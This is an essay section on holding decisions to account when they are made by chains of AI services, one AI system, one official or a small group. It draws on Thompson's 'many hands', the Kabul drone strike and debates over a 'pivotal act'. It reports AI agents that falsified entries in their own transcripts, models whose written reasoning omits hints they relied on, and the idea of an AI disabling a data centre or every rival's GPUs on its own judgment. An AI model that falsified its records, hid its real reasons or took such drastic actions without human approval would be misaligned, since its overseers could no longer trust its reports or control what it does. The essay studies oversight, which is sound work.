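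On the other hand, more services mean more places where something can go unrecorded. If any of the six services can message any other, the ministry has 15 pairs to monitor. With 20 services, it would have 190. Small gaps add up along a chain, as the earlier calculation with ten links showed, and cryptography can't fill them because it protects only what is in the log.

The specimen record contains such a gap. Assessor B received a summary of intercept 17, but no row shows who or what wrote it. The summary and the intercept have different fingerprints, so a committee that compared the two assessors' inputs by fingerprint alone would find no overlap. The ministry would also have had to log the summariser, with the intercept as its input and the summary as its output, to reveal the connection.

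### From research to a working court

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* comes closest to the committee's problem. It proposes a system for court-ordered surveillance in which judges, law enforcement and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions. They then prove in zero knowledge that those actions were consistent, and jointly compute totals for the public without revealing individual cases. This research demonstration shows that the cryptography runs efficiently, but it does not show whether judges and investigators would enter every action, or what a court would do if a proof failed.

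Solberg's measurements come from publicly available models, so they don't show how well the method would work inside a classified network either. Drexler's security precedents are older and mostly physical. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors could come and what they could examine. Trask and colleagues mention a possible link between the two approaches, noting that researchers looking for ways to verify nuclear warheads without revealing secrets had begun to borrow ideas from cryptography.

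### What no proof supplies

None of these tools establishes that the inputs were true. If intercept 17 is a forgery, the log will still preserve it, the hardware will confirm that version 4.2 read it, and the proof will show that version 4.2 answered yes. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* calls this the "source-integrity gap", and Song likewise does not cover whether information from external tools is true. A digital signature can show which listening station supplied the intercept, but not whether the people recorded were telling the truth.

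The tools also can't show that nothing happened outside the log. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes verified records of AI agents' actions, treats the completeness of the trace as its strongest assumption about deployment. Its partial remedy is to give only one component the credentials needed to act. The ministry could allow only the operating service to reach the data centre, and only after making a log entry. That would prevent an unrecorded shutdown, but a minister could still telephone the official beforehand to say which option to choose.

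Commitments made at the time would have exposed the FBI's missing Woods files and the documents agents later removed, but not the facts agents left out of the Carter Page applications.

Cryptography also cannot prove that the official exercised judgement. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence that somebody authorised an action from evidence that the action took place. The ministry could supply both kinds of evidence for the data centre, and could prove that C's dissent was in the file when somebody used the official's key to sign. The committee would still have to ask the official whether they read the dissent or gave it any weight.

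## Is the act of a single agent easier to hold to account?

If one person had decided to shut down the data centre, the committee would have fewer people to question. There would be no assessors to blame and no file that somebody else had put together. Decomposed services might therefore be harder to audit than the single agent they are supposed to improve on, depending on what kind of agent that is.

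The single agent may be a person, such as a minister who reads intercepts, decides a site is a threat and orders a technician to cut its power.

The single agent may also be an AI system. Suppose the ministry gave one system the job of protecting the country's networks, with permission to act. The system judges the data centre hostile and disables it, and the minister hears about it afterwards. The last human decision was to deploy the system, perhaps a year earlier.

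A pivotal act is much larger. For example, a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, might tell a powerful AI to disable every facility where a rival might build a dangerous system. These people would be responsible for the act, but it could also change who can hold them to account.

### One author, one moment

The minister is the clearest example of why a single agent's act might be easier to hold to account. The committee can call one witness and ask what the minister knew when giving the order. The minister can't defend the order by saying that two assessors had voted yes or that the legal service had passed the option. The minister has one decision to justify, and even a committee with three staff can examine it properly.

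Less of the record also has to be right, because with only one agent, small gaps can't add up from one agent to the next. A minister who expects to be held solely responsible has a strong reason to be careful. That minister may instead put off a necessary decision, but the committee would at least know who had delayed it.

But an order is seldom one person's work. Other people intercepted the messages, translated them and chose which ones to send to the minister. If the minister reasonably believed a false report, the committee has to investigate the people who produced it, and it may find that they kept worse records than software would have. The minister's own reasons may exist only in memory, and the minister will have had months before the hearing to make them sound better.

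### What divided work does to responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argues that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to make the person at the top answer for everything or to blame the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He would rather ask whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that official could have acted otherwise.

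Officials have familiar excuses on both points. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson discusses the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. This is often true in organisations, because people are replaceable. If all three assessors had voted yes, each supplier could say that the other two votes were enough. But the excuse only shifts responsibility to the others, who can use it too, so nobody ends up responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act.

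Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. So the person who chose the two-vote rule couldn't escape responsibility by saying that nobody had predicted the forgery of intercept 17. Intelligence is sometimes false, and whoever designs a voting rule should ask whether the voters rely on the same sources. Thompson also observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that somebody else set the options. The official in the data-centre case had three lawful options and rejected the two mildest.

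Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be hard to find anyone responsible for "the shutdown of a harmless site", but finding out who left the origin of assessor B's summary out of the official's file should be easier.

On this account, divided work makes responsibility harder to locate and easier to dodge, but does not abolish it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue against Thompson that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and arise mainly from the method people use to look for it. Thompson's later work is closer to this view than the disagreement suggests, since he says inquiries could pursue individuals much further than they usually do. He still sees a limit, because the individuals' combined faults may be far smaller than the harm. For example, four people in the ministry might each have made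 a small, forgivable mistake, and those mistakes together might lead to a war.

### Four barriers, and how many of them a single system avoids

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a group that includes Nissenbaum, apply the barriers to machine learning:

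- Many hands: several teams and companies build the software and hardware, and no one person makes all the decisions.
- Bugs: developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans who were at fault.
- Ownership without liability: companies own the software and profit from it, but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for the harm it does.

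Machine learning has made the barrier of "bugs" harder to deal with, because some error is built in. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94% of the time. As long as it keeps to that rate, its developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as expected. The supplier of assessor A could likewise say that the assessor is right in 85 cases out of 100, and that the data centre was one of the other 15. The committee shouldn't accept this, because an error rate doesn't explain why the assessor got this case wrong or whether somebody could have prevented it. As tools improve, it can also become negligent to allow an error that was once unavoidable.

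One large AI system has nearly all the same barriers as decomposed services. Somebody defines its task, others choose the data, and others train several versions, compare them and monitor the one selected. Many developers start from a model that another company trained, which many people also worked on. Replacing six services with one system leaves fewer programs in the trace, but it may not greatly reduce the number of people behind them.

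The AI system's action therefore looks like a single act only if the committee ignores how people built and deployed the system. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part but intended nothing, and an inquiry that ended with it would be poor. Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful about tracing harm back through ready-made models, which they consider a technical challenge that people can address.

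### The Kabul drone strike

A US drone strike in Kabul shows how responsibility can disappear in a divided process run by people. On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a missile hit a white Toyota Corolla. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. A few days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans at the city's airport (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*).

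In a press briefing, General Frank McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, gave the military's account of that day (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In 36 hours, the strike team and leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. A white Corolla came up repeatedly. When such a car stopped at a compound that analysts linked to Islamic State, the team followed it for eight hours. The team saw men load the boot with what it took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later the missile hit it.

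Officials defended the strike until an investigation by the *New York Times* suggested that the victims were civilians with no terrorist links. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, McKenzie admitted the mistake and said that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". When a reporter asked whether anybody would be held responsible, he replied that the investigation was continuing and that he could not discuss personnel issues.

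Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then spent 45 days on a separate review. His team saw the same data and video as the people who carried out the strike, along with their communications. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that the team interviewed 29 people and that Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands* reports that 22 of those he interviewed had been directly involved. Said found no violation of law and called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" that no particular individual had caused.

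The video did show a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said as saying that this was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who watched the footage afterwards. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls Said's reading remarkably generous. It also cites press reports that CIA analysts working elsewhere had noticed signs of children, but that a communications failure kept this information from reaching the operators in time. If those reports are right, the warning was lost between two parts of the process.

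Said recommended changes to the process, including adding a person to each strike team to question its conclusions, but left discipline to the commanders. McKenzie had declared himself fully responsible, yet he was one of the two generals whom the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for recommendations. Neither general proposed disciplining anyone, and Austin agreed. His spokesman, John Kirby, said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", according to Inquirer News' *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021).

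Said may have been right that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, in which case punishing someone would have been unjust. His statement that no individual caused the strike is much less convincing. Somebody identified the cargo as explosives, somebody judged the courtyard clear of civilians, and somebody authorised the missile. If any of them had decided differently, the family might have lived. An inquiry can find that these people helped cause the strike without finding them guilty, and it could then identify which judgement went wrong.

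Outsiders can't check whether Said's report does this, because it is classified. The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified, and the public can see only a notice that it contains classified information. The strike is consistent with Thompson's view that divided work hides responsibility, but also with a lenient inspector or with 22 people who made honest mistakes. Only somebody with access to the evidence could distinguish between these explanations.

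### One person to answer for the chain

Lawmakers could make one person answerable for the whole process, however many people and programs took part. Armies have a version of this in the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a court can convict a commander who knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and who failed to prevent or punish them. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for the atrocities of his troops in the Philippines. The trial held someone responsible, but it was less successful as an audit, because people still dispute how much Yamashita knew.

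The legal doctrine also requires subordinates to have committed a crime. Said found none in Kabul, so the doctrine did not apply. McKenzie accepted command responsibility in a looser, political sense. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this a familiar ritual, in which the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for other responsible people often ends early. In Kabul the search continued, but there were still no consequences. If the ministry disabled a harmless data centre by honest mistake, its minister could perform the same ritual.

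A law could hold a named official accountable without requiring a crime by giving them a specific duty in advance, such as ensuring that every dissent reaches the approval point. This works only if the official knows enough to carry out the duty, and the senior people who approved the Carter Page applications often didn't. Having the field agent swear to the facts, as the FBI later did, makes the signature more meaningful but moves the burden down the hierarchy. An official who is answerable for a system they don't control ends up in the moral crumple zone.

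Thompson proposes appointing people to oversee an organisation's design. They would have to watch for faults in its structure and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglected this, they would be to blame, even if many people contributed to a later failure. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. He also notes that overseers should be independent, but the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it. The ministry could appoint such an official to oversee the rule of two votes, the contents of the approval file and the sources that assessors share. The committee could then call that official about intercept 17, even if it never managed to decide between the suppliers of assessors A and B.

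An inquiry also has to be willing to name people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a bipartisan commission. It interviewed hundreds of people and read top secret documents, far better access than most committees have, but it declined to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this weakened its advice on reform. A reader who learns that "information was not shared" can't tell whose job to redesign. He prefers the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, whose members were mostly independent experts. It didn't assign specific blame either, but it traced the explosion to a series of identifiable mistakes.

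A named official could answer for a single AI system just as well as for six services, but could explain less about its decision. Separate traces from the six services let the official show the committee where a false premise entered the chain, while the best available explanation of a single system's decision may be the system's own written account.

### Can the committee rely on an AI's written reasoning?

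Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. To an auditor, this looks like better testimony than most people give, because it was written when the decision was made. If the single AI system had written "the site ignored two warnings, so a third would be useless" before disabling the data centre, the committee would know what to check.

But the text is another output of the network, and it may leave out what influenced the decision. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints to the answer in questions they gave to models, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Work by METR later that year was more encouraging about hard problems, where a model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. Planning how to disable the data centre would probably take many written steps, which the committee could follow. But a tendency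 to suspect sites in one particular country might influence the decision without appearing in the text.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Without it, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have found it much harder to establish the agents' purpose. But those agents had falsified some entries in their transcripts, so a committee should compare written reasoning with records that the system could not write to.

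Services built on language models have the same weakness, and assessor A's explanation of its vote deserves no more trust than a single agent's. But the committee can compare A's explanation with the seven intercepts A received. If the explanation relies on satellite images, it must be wrong, because A had none. A single system with all the evidence could have used any of it, so the committee could rule out fewer of its explanations.

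Good logs narrow this gap, as the tests by Chen and colleagues suggested. If the ministry logged every document its one system opened and every command it ran, the committee might learn nearly as much as it would from six services. But the committee would still find no human who had approved this shutdown, and could only ask whoever deployed the system what limits they had set and what testing had shown.

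### Who could review a pivotal act, and when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the best-known argument for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Careful developers who hold back only delay this. He argues that while few actors have AGI, one of them must perform a pivotal act, using it to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. He believes that no AI weak enough to be safe could do that. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate doing this and that the example mildly overestimates the power required.

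The argument leaves very little room for review beforehand. Yudkowsky writes that all known pivotal acts are outside what the public is willing to discuss, and he expects them to stay there, so a group that asked for permission would presumably not get it. The deadline is between months and a few years away. The group would also get only one attempt, since people would notice a failure and a bad enough one would kill everyone. Yudkowsky says he would take an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Given his premises, that is better than near-certain extinction, but it is hard to think of a decision that more people would want somebody to check first.

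Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, accepts much of this but not the conclusion. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause extinction if the world lets unsafe projects continue, and he thinks humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. He argues that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology so that one company doesn't have to make all the judgement calls. He adds that a team assembled for a pivotal act would feel pressure to use its power before competitors could shut it down, which would make the team hard to restrain even from inside.

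In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the change through several acts. This takes more coordination but involves less extreme risks. It would also give overseers time to review one step before the next begins. But it brings back the problem of many hands. If ten institutions worked together to close dangerous AI projects and closed a harmless one by mistake, an investigator would find it much harder to establish who was responsible than if one group had given one order.

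A reader replied to Critch's first post that people who favour pivotal acts don't expect to persuade institutions such as the United Nations, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader may well be right about the politics. If so, the act goes ahead because the available overseers would have refused or ignored the request, and there is effectively no accountability beforehand.

Afterwards, the committee might know exactly who gave the order and still be unable to impose any consequences. If the group had burned the world's chips and had no other power, the police could arrest its members, but if it kept the only advanced AI, courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against the group. A pivotal act is meant to stop others from building such an AI, so the group would hold a monopoly unless it gave up its own system or handed control to somebody else. Punishment would also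 be a weak deterrent for people who believed everyone would otherwise die.

It is also unclear who should judge a pivotal act. Cooper and colleagues argue that the people an act has harmed, or their representatives, should be part of the forum that judges it. A pivotal act would affect people in almost every country, and no existing body can both represent them all and compel the group to appear.

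### Scores on the five tests

The scores below are rough judgements. They assume a minister who decides alone, an AI system with ordinary logs and no approval of individual actions, a group that tells no outsider beforehand, and a ministry that keeps full traces of its services but controls who may read them. Other assumptions would change the scores. For example, a minister who had to write down the grounds before giving the order would score much higher on the record, and a law naming one official to answer for the services would raise their score on the last test.

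| Test | One person's order | One AI system's action | Pivotal act by a small group | Decomposed services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete and true | Weak: the grounds may exist only in the minister's memory | Fair: software can log inputs and commands, but the system may be able to falsify entries | Weak: the group has reasons to hide its plans and controls any record it keeps | Fair: each service leaves a trace, but small gaps add up and messages can bypass the log |
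| An investigator can trace causes | Fair: the author is obvious, but the error may lie with the people who supplied the intelligence | Weak: any of the evidence may have influenced the action, and the written reasoning may omit what did | Fair: the order has known authors, but the AI's choice of method may be hard to explain | Fair: investigators can compare each service's inputs and outputs, but they often miss the failing step |
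| The human approval reflects judgement | Good: the minister weighed the decision and can face questions about it | Weak: a human approved the deployment, not this action | Fair: the group chose to act, but perhaps in haste and on an AI's advice | Uncertain: an official approved the action, perhaps without reading the file |
| Overseers have access and capacity | Fair: there is one decision to examine, but the minister can keep the grounds secret | Weak: there may be thousands of actions, and few overseers can examine the system | Very weak: nobody outside knows beforehand, and the group may be able to refuse afterwards | Fair: overseers can sample decisions and verify some facts without seeing secrets, if the ministry has to cooperate |
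| Overseers can make someone answer | Good: one person gave the order and can lose office over it | Weak: software has nothing to lose, and its supplier and operator can blame each other | Very weak: the act may leave no court or parliament able to impose consequences | Weak: suppliers, designers and the official can each point to somebody else |
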